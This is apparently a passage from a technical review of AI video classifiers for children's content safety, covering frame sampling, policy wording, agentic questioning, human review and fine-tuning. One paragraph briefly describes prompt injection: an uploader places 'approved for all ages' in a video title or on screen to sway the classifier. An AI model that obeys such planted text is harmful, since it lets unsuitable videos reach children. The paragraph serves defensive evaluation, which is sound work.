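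Dubbing one video into several languages helps separate errors caused by the language from errors caused by the customs on screen. The operator should also report false positives and false negatives for each language and culture, so that any differences are visible. Measuring these differences reliably takes more videos than most tests have. With about 100 videos per country, Gemini's kappa on the French videos could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.03 to 0.52. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% to 80%, an operator needs about 200 unsuitable videos in each language.

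### Separating frame selection from understanding

The Video Thinking Test shows one way to find out why a classifier failed. For *Towards Video Thinking Test*, Zhang, Chew and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 YouTube Shorts, all under 65 seconds. Annotators wrote a difficult question about each video, such as which player's head a man tapped, and had to make sure that 80 evenly spaced frames were enough to answer it. Two other annotators checked this. The models then received 80 frames, so missing frames did not cause their wrong answers.

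People answered 84% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 37%, and GPT-4o without the video 9%. People kept improving as the number of frames rose to 64, while the models levelled off at about 8. "Understanding" here includes making out small details, which a model can miss in a frame where a person sees them. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of three models, including GPT-4o, had got wrong at least once, which makes the gap between people and models larger than it would be on ordinary questions.

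Each question also had four variants, including a misleading one that asked, for example, whether the man had tapped player 9 when he had tapped player 8. GPT-4o answered all the variants correctly for only 36% of the videos where it got the original question right, compared with 64% for people. A safety classifier needs a similar check, in which the operator rewords the policy without changing its meaning and counts how many verdicts change.

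The gap between people and models has closed on at least one newer test. GPT-6 Astra scored 79% and human volunteers 55% on the 840 questions in *Video-Index*, released in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra could use software tools to choose its own frames and enlarge parts of them. On matched questions, Claude Opus 5 was about 20 points more accurate with the same tools than with a fixed set of small frames.

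An operator can apply the same idea to any video the classifier wrongly passed, by giving the model a little more help each time:

| What the model receives | Likely fault if the verdict is now right |
|---|---|
| Frames that people have confirmed show Pip on the lit stove | Frame selection |
| The same frames, enlarged around the stove | Lost detail or clutter |
| The same frames, with the question "Is anyone touching something hot?" | Not noticing the danger without a hint |
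| A written account of the scene | Not recognising the scene in pictures |

If the verdict is still wrong after the written account, the model is probably misapplying the policy. Testers also need to run the same steps on a version with a cold stove, because a leading question may make the model flag everything.

Wu and colleagues ask three questions about each harmful video to distinguish failures to perceive what it shows from failures to understand what it means. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 96% correctly when the evidence was directly observable, 85% when it had to infer the clip's meaning, and 66% when the answer depended on outside knowledge. People scored at least 96% on all three. On the Chinese videos alone, models' scores fell most on the questions that needed outside knowledge, which suggests that cultural knowledge was a bigger problem than perception. However, the test contains no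 harmless videos, so a model that assumes every video is harmful would not be penalised.

### Faults that make a score too high

Data leakage happens when information from the test reaches the model beforehand. One common cause is cutting videos into clips and dividing the clips at random between training and test data. If each video yields ten clips and 80% of all clips go into training, the chance that none of the other nine clips from a test clip's video are in the training data is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. A model can then do well by recognising details such as Pip's kitchen wallpaper. Wu and colleagues avoided this by keeping each video in only one part of the data.

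Even that may not be enough, because channels reuse characters, sets and whole scenes. *Video-Index* found that a tenth of the questions in its collection used videos that also appeared in another test. Keeping all of a channel's videos, including copies uploaded elsewhere, on the same side of the split is safer. Public videos may also have been in a commercial model's training data, so some of the test videos should be newer than the model. A zero-shot classifier can benefit from leakage too, if the operator keeps rewriting the policy until the test score improves, so the final score should come from videos that nobody looked at while writing the policy.

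Labels can favour the model being tested if a similar model helped to produce them. *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) includes "ground truth" labels for the 19,422 YouTube videos, and GPT-4-Turbo cast one of the three votes behind them. A later GPT model prone to the same mistakes could score well by repeating them. The dataset also includes separate human labels, which are a fairer standard. *T2Vs Meet VLMs* describes a dataset for which three models debated whether each image or video was harmful, and reports that the resulting labels aligned well with human ones.

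Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a test of AI video generators, all three model judges agreed on 62% of 32,592 outputs, but people who inspected the results found that the judges had missed harm created by sound and picture together. Models can save time by drafting labels, but people who haven't seen the drafts should label at least a random sample of the test set, including videos that all the models agreed on.

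A classifier can have high overall recall and still miss most videos of one kind. Suppose a test has 180 frightening videos, of which the classifier catches 162, and 20 that show something dangerous to copy, of which it catches 4. Overall recall is 83%, but recall on the second group is 20%. That figure is rough because the group is small, and the true value could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The operator should report recall for each label separately, with the number of videos behind it, and look for more examples of the rare labels.

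Refusals can also distort the average. Gemini refused to judge about 1% of the videos in Saffari and Pierri's full audit, but nearly 5% of those in search results for nudity. Leaving refusals out of the score would therefore remove some of the most explicit videos from the test. Each refusal should instead be scored by what the service does with the video. If the service allows an unsuitable video when the model refuses to answer, that is a false negative.

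## What can be improved without retraining the model?

An operator who knows why a classifier fails can often improve it without changing the model. If the sampled frames missed Pip's stove, the operator can change how the software selects frames. If the frames showed the stove but the model misapplied the rule, a clearer policy may help. If the model described the kitchen but not what a toddler might copy, asking it more specific questions may help. Human reviewers can decide some of the cases that software can't settle.

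### Choosing better frames

Sampling frames at regular intervals doesn't account for what happens in a video. At one frame every two seconds, a title card that stays up for ten seconds gets five frames, while a burn shown for half a second will probably get none. An alternative is to divide the video into shots, which are runs of frames recorded without interruption, and take frames from each. Shot detection software examines a short stretch of frames at a time, scores how likely each frame is to be a shot boundary, and marks a cut wherever the score passes a threshold.

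Finding cuts is fairly fast. *Faster than real-time detection of shot boundaries, sampling structure and dynamic keyframes* (Fassold, 2025) describes a detector that runs four times faster than real time, so it would take about 30 seconds to process Pip's two-minute cartoon.

The benefit depends on how the cartoon is edited. Here are three possible edits, with the chance that 64 frames include one particular short shot. If there are more shots than frames, the software picks shots at random:

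| Edit of the two-minute cartoon | Length of the important shot | Evenly spaced frames | At least one frame per shot, where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 shots, most of them long | Half a second | 27% | 100% |
| 120 shots of equal length | One second | 53% | 53% |
| 240 shots of equal length | Half a second | 27% | 27% |

Shot detection works by moving frames from long shots to short ones. If every shot is short, there are no spare frames to move. Shot detection can also fail on slow video. If Pip crosses the whole kitchen in one 20-second shot, a single frame from that shot may show the drawers and not the stove.

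Detectors also make more mistakes on some kinds of video. In *PERSIST*, Lin, Stippel and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used detector, TransNetV2, which had an F1 of 0.96 on a BBC nature series but 0.80 on short online videos. Faster cutting may not be the only reason, because the short videos also had far more dissolves and other gradual transitions.

In another test, on 2,727 clips with artificial disturbances, TransNetV2 falsely detected 476 cuts at flashes, 420 at text appearing on screen and 79 at fast camera pans. A busy children's video may contain all three, and each false cut can use up frames that would otherwise go to a real shot.

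PERSIST, the detector that Lin and colleagues built, tells real cuts from flashes by checking whether the picture stays different or soon returns to normal. It reduced the total number of false cuts on these clips from 1,459 to 723 while finding about as many real transitions. On ordinary online footage, the reduction was 23%. But for child safety, a picture that appears for a quarter of a second may be what the operator needs to find, so software that ignores brief changes when it looks for cuts needs another way to catch them.

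TikTok uses a method that looks for them directly. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, present InfoShot, which starts by using an image encoder to turn each frame into a list of numbers. It compares two frames, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The result is close to 1 when the frames have similar content. InfoShot splits the video where the frames before and after a point differ most, then takes one typical and one unusual frame from each piece. Suppose a piece has four frames of an ordinary kitchen and one of Pip's burning tail. If the kitchen frames have a similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.40 with the burn frame, each kitchen frame has an average similarity of 0.81 to the other four frames, while the burn frame has an average of 0.40, so it would be the unusual frame.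 InfoShot also considers how much a frame differs from its neighbours.

The researchers tested InfoShot on 8,000 artificial videos, each with a picture inserted for less than a second. Each method could choose one frame for every two seconds of video. The table shows how often the chosen frames included the inserted picture:

| Type of insertion | Even spacing | TransNetV2 | InfoShot |
|---|---|---|---|
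| Colours matched to the background | 11% | 96% | 98% |
| Background flashes throughout the video | 10% | 17% | 87% |
| Picture slides in like a curtain | 19% | 81% | 88% |
| Small picture in part of the screen | 11% | 10% | 65% |
| Average | 13% | 51% | 85% |

Choosing the frames with the highest TransNetV2 cut scores did little better than spacing frames evenly when the whole video flashed. Dividing the video into shots was not enough for InfoShot either. Its average fell from 85% to 9% when the researchers kept the shots but replaced the unusual frame with a random one.

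The gain was much smaller on real footage. In videos of crime and violence, sampled at one frame every ten seconds, InfoShot caught 63.8% of events, compared with 60.6% for even spacing. These events probably lasted much longer than the artificial insertions, so even spacing already caught most of them. The paper also reports substantially higher recall for brief harmful content in TikTok's own moderation, but gives no figures.

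InfoShot is particularly weak on fast cutting. It takes two frames from every piece, so with 64 frames it can divide a video into at most 32 pieces. If Pip's cartoon cuts every second, each piece contains nearly four shots on average. The frames in a piece may then all differ from one another, so that the burn no longer stands out.

Other similarity-based methods keep the frames that least resemble the rest. *Swift Sampling* tested one, Cosine Uniqueness, which tended to choose title cards and end screens. On the general test Video-MME, it lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 58.3% with evenly spaced frames to 55.7%, and it increased computation by 60%. The paper's own method predicts each frame from the trend in the frames before it and keeps the frames that deviate most from the prediction. This raised accuracy to 59.0% and added only 2% to the computation, although, as described earlier,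 it lowered accuracy on fast videos. In a fast stretch, nearly every frame deviates from the prediction, so a large deviation is little help in choosing which frames to keep.

Both methods chose 32 frames from a pool of 128 evenly spaced ones. In a two-minute cartoon, the pool would have one frame every 0.94 seconds, so a burn shown for half a second would have only a 53% chance of being in it, and neither method can select a frame that isn't in the pool. InfoShot largely avoids this problem by examining about ten frames a second.

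The operator can also give the software a question and let it find the frames that match. In *KFS-Bench* (2025), a comparison of frame selection methods, the best method beat even spacing on one group of questions by 4.4 points with 32 frames and 2.3 points with 64. On another group, one question-based method scored 2.2 points below even spacing. These methods can also be slow. In a small timing test by Zhao and colleagues, two took 4.9 and 12 seconds per video, compared with 0.86 seconds for InfoShot. A search for "hot stove" might find Pip's, but searching doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought to list.

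Better frame selection improves only the first stage of the pipeline. In the tests of brief events described earlier, models often answered wrongly even when they received the right frames.

### Rewriting the policy

A shorter policy can help a model that has the evidence but doesn't apply the rules to it. At TikTok, Beliaev and colleagues cut the policy for sensitive content, the category where GPT-4o had done worst, from 4,023 words to 96. False negatives fell by 0.07 and false positives rose by 0.01, both as shares of the whole dataset, and AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.79. In a balanced set of 500 videos, GPT-4o would catch about 35 more sensitive videos and wrongly flag about 5 more harmless ones.

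The rise in AUC shows that GPT-4o got better at ranking sensitive videos above the others, and did not just flag more videos overall. But it still missed about two-thirds of the sensitive videos, and its AUC remained far below the 0.95 of TikTok's own classifier.

The trade-off would be less attractive on a real service. Half the dataset was harmless, so an increase of 0.01 means GPT-4o wrongly flagged about another 2% of the harmless videos. If 100 out of 10,000 videos on a service are sensitive, the shorter policy would catch about 14 more of them and wrongly flag about 200 more harmless videos. The published figures are rounded, so the number of extra wrong flags could be anywhere from 100 to 300.

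Beliaev and colleagues suggest that a long list of specific conditions makes the model give a low score to anything that doesn't match one of them, while a short description lets it generalise. This is plausible, but they tested only one shortened policy in one category. Length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did better with the 934-word policy on shocking content than with the 713-word policy on clickbait.

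The exact wording may also have mattered. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on moderation by comparison with earlier cases, even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions about the same content. An operator should therefore choose between several short versions by testing them on videos that are not in the final test.

A more detailed policy can help when a short definition is too vague for the model to apply reliably. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for information about a type of harmful content and organises what it finds into a policy. On a text moderation test, these policies raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for one small open model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for another, compared with using only the brief information the system started from. The gains were largest for more subjective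 categories such as violence, harassment and self-harm. For sexual content, the difference was at most 0.01.

The two results are compatible, since a policy can be too long in one place and too vague in another. "Dangerous behaviour" is short but vague. "Flag any character who touches something hot or sharp, unless the video makes the danger clear" is a little longer but specifies what the model should look for in Pip's kitchen. Shortening a policy can also remove an exception that matters to a minority of families. If only a sentence on page nine covered the village's harvest feast, a 96-word version would probably omit it.

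Another way to simplify the task is to divide it. TikTok's clickbait policy had eight subcategories, and Beliaev and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a separate score on each. They combined the scores by taking the average, by taking the highest, or by linear regression, which weights each score to fit the labels. All three methods did better than a single prompt, and the regression also beat TikTok's production classifier at high precision. However, the researchers don't say whether they chose the weights using videos separate from the test videos, so the regression result may be too favourable. Adding labelled examples to the prompt did not significantly improve performance.

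For child safety, the way of combining the scores matters a lot. If Pip's cartoon scores 90 for copyable danger and 0 for seven other risks, the average is 11 and the highest score is 90. One serious risk is enough to make a video unsuitable, so the highest score is the better choice here. But it also gives the classifier eight chances to make a false positive. If each question wrongly flags 2% of harmless videos, and the mistakes are independent, the combined rate is

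1 − 0.98⁸ = 0.15, or 15%.

A good policy also can't stop people from trying to manipulate the model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that rules in a prompt are not stable enough on their own, partly because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the material it processes. Someone uploading a children's video could put "approved for all ages" in the title or on screen. The operator can tell the model to treat such text only as evidence about the video, but has to test whether this works.

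### Questioning the model repeatedly

Some risks are visible in the frames but easy to overlook in a single pass. Mi and colleagues designed QVRS-E, the questioning system for their preschool test, to catch these risks. Its four agents are copies of the same model. One asks about possible risks, one inspects 64 frames, one decides whether the evidence is sufficient and one writes the report.

Before the first question, the inspecting agent writes a general description of the frames. For Pip, the questioning agent might then ask whether anything in the kitchen is hot and whether the kitten touches it. If the answers aren't enough, the agent that checks the evidence suggests what to ask next. The questioning agent can look up notes on earlier videos, including which questions were useful, as well as the experts' rules.

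Mi and colleagues measured the contribution of the rules and the questioning by adding them to Qwen3-VL-8B separately and together:

| | Micro-F1, 26 labels | First label correct, 26 labels | Micro-F1, 6 categories | Macro-F1, 6 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 0.24 | 48% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| With expert rules | 0.36 | 46% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| With repeated questioning | 0.43 | 54% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
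| With both | 0.45 | 62% | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The paper's tables show that questioning contributes more than the expert rules do on the 26 detailed labels, although its discussion at one point describes the questioning-only version as the one without questioning. On the six broad categories, the rules alone achieve nearly all of the improvement in micro-F1 and have the best macro-F1. An operator who needs only broad categories could therefore start by adding expert rules, which is much simpler than running four agents.

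The system also makes a small model competitive with larger ones. Qwen3-VL-8B with both additions scored higher than GPT-4o (0.39) and lower than Gemini-3-Flash (0.50). Mi and colleagues tested those two models only without the additions, so it is unclear how much a stronger model would gain.

Part of the improvement may come from listing more risks rather than recognising them more accurately. With only the expert rules added, the model's first label was correct slightly less often, but at least one of its first three labels was correct 70% of the time, up from 55%. This would be expected if the model had started to name more risks per video. On the six categories, a program that flagged everything would score roughly 0.64 by the earlier estimate, so 0.70 is a modest result. The system may also flag more harmless videos, as it did with the stiff cartoon pig. If it saves a wrong conclusion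 in its notes on earlier videos and consults it later, it could repeat the mistake on other videos.

Repeated questioning also takes more computation. If each of the three agents in the loop runs once per round, a video that needs three rounds takes 11 model calls, including the first description and the final report. Four of those calls involve the 64 frames. Mi and colleagues leave real-time speed to future work.

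Asking more questions about the same 64 frames can't recover a scene they missed. An agent that could request new frames from part of the video might find the scene, but only if something prompted it to look there. A singed tail in a later frame might prompt it to go back to the stove. If the tail looked normal again by the next sampled frame, the frames would show no sign that anything had happened.

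### Sending videos to people

People can judge some videos that models find ambiguous, especially if the reviewers know the language and customs on screen. Since human review is expensive, a common idea is to send people only the uncertain cases. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 videos, of which 100 are unsuitable:

| Score | Videos | Unsuitable | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 9,000 | 20 | Pass |
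| 0.3 to 0.7 | 700 | 40 | Send to a reviewer |
| Above 0.7 | 300 | 40 | Block |

Human review cost 65 cents per video in the brand-safety test. At that rate, reviewing the middle group would cost $455, compared with $6,500 for all 10,000 videos. If the reviewers caught 39 of the 40 unsuitable videos in the middle group, the service would block 79 of the 100 in total. Reviewers would never see most of the remaining 21, because the classifier passed them with high confidence.

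Confident mistakes like these are common. In TikTok's test, many of the sensitive videos that GPT-4o missed had scores far below the threshold. Pip's cartoon could also get a very low score if no sampled frame showed the stove, because everything the model received would look harmless. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the videos that pass. They would have to check 450 videos on average to find each of the 20 in the table, but the sample would show how often the classifier makes such mistakes. An operator could also run two differently worded policies and send a video to a person whenever the verdicts differ.

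Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, uses human review differently. On 27 July 2026 it announced new recommendation software for its minors' mode, which starts when a user switches the mode on and enters a date of birth. According to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (*抖音优化适龄推荐算法*, 2026), a multimodal model first searches Douyin's videos for ones that may suit minors. Human experts then choose which of these enter a special collection for minors, and a second multimodal model assigns each chosen video to an age group.

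People review the videos that the first model classifies as suitable, including those it is confident about. This protects children better against confident mistakes than reviewing only the uncertain videos. If the model passes 20% of unsuitable videos and reviewers pass 3%, then 0.6% of unsuitable videos get through both checks. The true figure would probably be higher, because the model and the reviewers can make the same mistake.

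However, a harmless video rejected by the first model never reaches a reviewer. If that model misunderstands a dialect, good videos in that dialect will be missing from the collection, and the reviewers will have no way to notice. A platform with a huge supply of videos may accept these losses, but they could leave some children with little to watch in their own language.

The collection is large for a system in which people select the videos. *抖音宣布优化适龄推荐算法* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, puts it at 7.7 million videos, with about 6,000 more added each day. At that rate, it would take about three and a half years to collect 7.7 million, so most of the videos were probably there before the new software. It is unclear from the announcement whether people rechecked the older videos.

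It also gives no error rates. 方, 吴 and 杨 (2026) of Beijing Normal University had found practical problems with Chinese minors' modes in general, including in the supply of content and in technical protection. Their article appeared about two months before Douyin's announcement, so it doesn't show whether the new software has helped.

Assigning videos to age groups may be the weakest part of the process. *抖音宣布优化适龄推荐算法，引入多模态大语言模型* (杨, 2026) reports that the model considers a video's text, pictures and sound, how hard it is to understand, and what values it promotes. Children can press "not interested" on a video, but the announcement mentions no human check after the model has assigned the age group. A reviewer could rightly accept a knife-skills video meant for teenagers, and the model could then recommend it to a six-year-old.

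## How much does fine-tuning on customised data help?

Training a model on labelled examples can improve it far more than rewriting its instructions. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, training raised one model's accuracy from 53% to 92%. But results like this come from tests on videos that resemble the training examples. Training also can't recover a scene that frame sampling missed.

### What changes inside the model

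A language model's answers depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its original training produced. Fine-tuning adjusts the model using examples with known answers. For each example, the training software checks how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, then changes the weights slightly to raise it. The quantity it tries to reduce is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

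Here x is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the N tokens of the correct answer. If the answer is a single token meaning "unsuitable" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory. A common alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and k columns, the adapted table is

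W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 contains 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026), a paper on classifying Nepali memes, trains about 0.5% of the model's weights to detect hate speech and 0.25% to detect sentiment.

Adapters can be added to the picture encoder as well as to the language model that writes the answer. *General Hazard Detection* (2026), which checks pictures against written rules, trains 1.2 million weights in the picture encoder and 20 million in the language model, out of 7.1 billion in total. Because the original model stays the same, an operator could keep one copy of it and load a different adapter for each community. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a model that already switches adapters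 depending on whether the input is text, pictures or sound.

### What a customised example contains

A full training example for Pip's cartoon could have four parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Video | Sampled frames, title, transcript and on-screen text |
| Policy | Flag any character who touches something hot or sharp, unless the video makes the danger clear |
| Label | Unsuitable |
| Reason | Pip walks across a lit stove, and the other animals laugh at the burn |

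Many systems give a label without a reason, because a one-word answer takes less work to produce and check. But a model trained only on labels can learn the wrong cues. Wu and colleagues warn that a model can reach high accuracy by reacting to particular words or obvious visual signs without understanding why a video is harmful. A reason connects the label to the detail that justified it.

Four systems from 2025 show how much training can achieve on short videos. *MTikGuard System* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) classifies TikTok videos for children. Two other papers come from TikTok. *Reasoning-Enhanced Domain-Adaptive Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prepares a model for many kinds of violation at once, and *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines a fine-tuned model with a filter that takes little compute. *VLM as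 Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents KuaiMod, Kuaishou's system.

| System | Training data | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTikGuard | 2,762 labelled videos | 86.7% accuracy, pictures only | 89.4% accuracy |
| TikTok's pretraining study | 300,000 videos about three issues | 71.2% accuracy on a fourth issue | 77.2% accuracy on the fourth issue |
| Filter-and-Refine | 100,000 moderation examples and 200,000 general ones | F1 of 0.37 for an older classifier, 0.31 for the untrained model | F1 of 0.61 |
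| KuaiMod | 24,562 labelled videos | 52.7% accuracy for the untrained model | 92.4% accuracy |

### MTikGuard and the limits of more data

MTikGuard sorts videos into four groups: safe, adult content, harmful content and suicide. A vision network called TimeSformer analyses the frames, while separate programs recognise speech and on-screen text. DistilBERT, a small language model that does not write answers, converts the recognised text into numbers, and another small network combines the results to assign a label. The system therefore can't explain a verdict or follow a rewritten policy. Its accuracy is stronger evidence for the value of labelled examples than for the value of large language models.

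Nguyen and colleagues added 775 newly labelled videos to an existing collection of 3,948, for a total of 4,723. But the version that scored 89.4% was trained on the original collection, part of which they kept for testing. The best version trained on the larger collection scored 88.5%. The test contains 790 videos, so the difference is seven videos and could easily be chance. A version that used only the pictures scored 89.0%, or three fewer correct videos than the best version.

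The score may understate how well MTikGuard would work as a simple filter. It sometimes mistakes one harmful category for another, which counts as an error even though a service would block the video either way.

### Preparing a model for issues it has not seen

A platform that discovers a new kind of harmful video may have no labelled examples of it. Wang, Sun and colleagues tested whether training on other issues would help. They used 100,000 videos for each of three issues, covering sexually suggestive content, unoriginal content and fake engagement. Another multimodal model wrote three kinds of exercise from these videos. In the first, the model being trained described details relevant to an issue. In the second, it answered questions that people had derived from the moderation rules, such as whether private body parts were visible. In the third, it combined the answers into a step-by-step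 verdict.

The researchers then tested the model on shocking graphic content, which the exercises had not covered. Training raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 71.2% to 77.2%. Training on descriptions alone did not raise it, so the questions and reasoning probably mattered. But with the same method, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 73.9%. The gain on unseen issues therefore depends on the model, and two models are too few to predict which others would benefit.

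Qwen sometimes gave a wrong answer with correct reasoning. In one case, it answered "Yes" when asked whether a video was unoriginal, then explained that the video appeared to be original. The prompt required the answer before the reason.

Labelled examples of the new issue helped much more than exercises on other issues. After fine-tuning on such examples, the ordinary LLaVA model reached 89.9%, and the model already trained on the exercises reached 95.1%. The two models differed less than this 5-point gap suggests, because they ranked the videos almost equally well (AUC 0.992 and 0.993). The training labels were 10% positive but the test set was 50% positive, so the ordinary model may just have needed a lower threshold.

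With half the labels, the specially prepared model scored 95.4%. This suggests an operator may need fewer examples than it expects, although Wang, Sun and colleagues did not report the ordinary model's score with half the labels.

### A cheap filter before an expensive model

Filter-and-Refine has two stages. A fast program, the router, compares each new video with a collection of known violations and discards the 97.5% that seem least risky. A fine-tuned multimodal model judges the rest. It answers "yes" or "no", and the software converts the model's raw scores for the two words, a and b, into a probability:

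P(yes) = exp(a) ÷ [exp(a) + exp(b)]

The widely quoted gain of 66.5% is relative. F1 rose by 24.5 points, from 0.368 with TikTok's older type of classifier to 0.613 with the new model. The new model needed only 2% as many human-labelled examples, probably because it had already learned a great deal about pictures and language. Part of the improvement may instead have come from the choice of training examples. Wang, Shi and colleagues matched them to the videos coming out of the router, which also supplied the test videos. They don't say whether the older classifier had that advantage.

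The test also ignores every violation that the router discards. If the router keeps 80% of unsuitable videos and the model catches 70% of those, the whole system catches

0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, or 56%.

The researchers acknowledge this risk but do not publish the router's recall. The router would probably miss Pip's cartoon if the collection of known violations contained fights and nudity but no cartoon animals on stoves.

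In live use, the system acted on 41% more videos on average across 12 issues, and adding the multimodal model raised precision by 19%. According to the paper, the system needs 1.5% of the computation required to run the model on every video. That is less than the 2.5% of videos that reach the model, so something besides this filtering must also reduce the computation.

### Learning from past cases

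KuaiMod's training examples include reasons for their labels. After people had chosen the labels, a large model received each video with its label and explained why the label was right. It then rearranged the explanation into the order a moderator might follow, from a description of the video to a verdict. People checked the results and corrected faulty ones. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters learned from these examples.

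A second round of training, called direct preference optimisation, used pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same video to make the correct answer more likely relative to the incorrect one. Accuracy was 92.4% with KuaiMod's full method, 87.4% without the second round and 86.7% without the initial explanations. Another model, Intern-VL, reached 89.8% with the full method and 82.3% when trained on labels alone. Training on explanations and corrected mistakes therefore seems to improve accuracy beyond what labels alone achieve.

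KuaiMod caught 85% of the violations in its test and wrongly flagged 2% of the acceptable videos. But the test was easier than ordinary moderation. It used 1,000 videos on which the annotators agreed. The acceptable videos had no reports and almost no dislikes, while the violations came from videos that had attracted many reports, dislikes or negative comments. KuaiMod also receives viewers' comments as input. An angry comment could help it recognise a violation, but a new upload has no comments.

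In live use, reports from viewers fell by 24% in one version of Kuaishou's app and by 19% in another, which is good evidence that KuaiMod removed videos people disliked. These results have a similar limitation, though, because KuaiMod judged only videos that viewers had already reported more than five times. A three-year-old is unlikely to report Pip, and many children could have watched a video before it received that many reports.

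To keep up with new trends, Lu and colleagues look for videos where KuaiMod's verdict conflicts with viewers' reactions. People decide which is right, and the model trains on a few hundred of these cases, as often as once a day. If viewers object to an acceptable video, the training example includes an explanation of what might upset them and why the video still doesn't break the rules. This is meant to stop the policy from drifting towards whatever annoys the most vocal viewers.

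### A closer test from 2026

The most relevant recent experiment, *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), concerns teenagers. The researchers labelled 3,510 videos from Kuaishou and its rival Douyin, half of them harmful. About a third of the harmful videos sexualise minors, so detecting them overlaps with the separate task of finding abuse imagery. The others include dangerous stunts, smoking and attempts to recruit minors for scams. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with a LoRA adapter on 3,160 of the videos and tested it on the other 350.

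| | Accuracy | Harmful videos caught | Harmless videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, instructions only | 64% | 31% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instructions only | 69% | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen-VL-MAX, 128 examples in the prompt | 80% | 76% | 17% |
| Smaller classifier trained on the same data | 93% | 91% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 94% | 92% | 3% |

The two models that had only instructions missed more than half of the harmful videos, and the one with 128 examples in its prompt missed about a quarter. Fine-tuning almost certainly helped, but how much is unclear because the researchers do not report results for Qwen3-VL-8B before fine-tuning. The smaller classifier, which combined text and pictures without a large language model, got only six fewer videos right than the fine-tuned model, so most of the advantage over the untrained models probably came from the labelled data.

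On 1,000 further videos from live feeds, the fine-tuned model had a precision of 95.6% and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless videos. The published figures imply that about 490 of the 1,000 were harmful, a far higher share than in an ordinary feed. When the researchers ran the classifier on 168,165 recommended videos, it flagged 10,268 (6.1%). If it wrongly flagged harmless videos at the same 4.3% rate, about 7,000 of the 10,268 would be false positives. Either the rate was lower on ordinary feeds, or most of the flagged videos were harmless.

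### Teaching a local standard

Fine-tuning is well suited to rules that a general model doesn't know or tends to apply differently. Zhou and colleagues based their categories on Chinese regulations for protecting minors online. One category covers videos that encourage dropping out of school, vandalising property or wasting a lot of food. When models sorted harmful videos into categories, the fine-tuned model's precision for this one was 92%, compared with 66% for the larger Qwen-VL-MAX with 128 examples in its prompt. The test had only 37 videos in the category, but the difference suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model what belongs in a category more fully than examples in the prompt can.

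The same adapter could work badly outside China, where some parents might see nothing unsuitable about a food fight. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, found a similar limit with hateful memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. Models fine-tuned on one language could do well on a closely related one, such as a Spanish-trained model judging Italian memes, but their performance collapsed on more distant languages. General models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash were more consistent.

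Fine-tuning may also be unnecessary in some cases. Wang, Ren and colleagues improved detection by adding one example per label, chosen by native speakers, to the prompt. Writing the prompt in the local language often helped too, although it made GPT-4o-mini worse on average when the prompt contained no examples. An operator could try both before collecting thousands of labels. The tests used captioned images, so the results may not carry over to video, and the Filipino project described earlier has not yet reported results.

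Fine-tuning can also fix one group's judgement in place. Suppose ten people label videos like the harvest film, and seven consider them unsuitable. If the training data include every vote, the average loss for a predicted probability p is

−[0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A classifier that flags everything above 0.5 will then flag every such video, and the view of the other three people will have no effect on the verdicts. If the seven live abroad and the three live in the village, the people who know the custom best lose every time.

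Adding reasons to the labels can hide this problem. A model that has to explain the label "animal cruelty" will probably write a convincing paragraph about the knife and the goat, and reviewers who share the labeller's background may see nothing to correct. In Nguyen and colleagues' labelling process, new annotators first practised on 100 videos from the original collection, and the researchers checked how closely their labels matched the existing ones. This process can carry the original standard over to new labels, along with any mistakes in it.

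### Why training cannot restore a missing scene

Suppose an operator fine-tunes a classifier on 100 two-minute cartoons like Pip's, using 12 frames from each. A three-second stove scene will appear in the frames from about 30 of them. The other 70 or so will show an ordinary kitchen with the label "unsuitable", so the model will learn nothing from them at best, and at worst will learn to flag kitchens.

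New labels cannot help a model detect a scene that falls between the sampled frames, because the model never receives that scene. UNIVID, a ByteDance system that Yang and colleagues trained on about 6.9 million examples, still samples frames at even intervals. An operator preparing training data should therefore check that the sampled frames contain the scene that justified each label. The operator also has to improve the sampling that the finished classifier uses.

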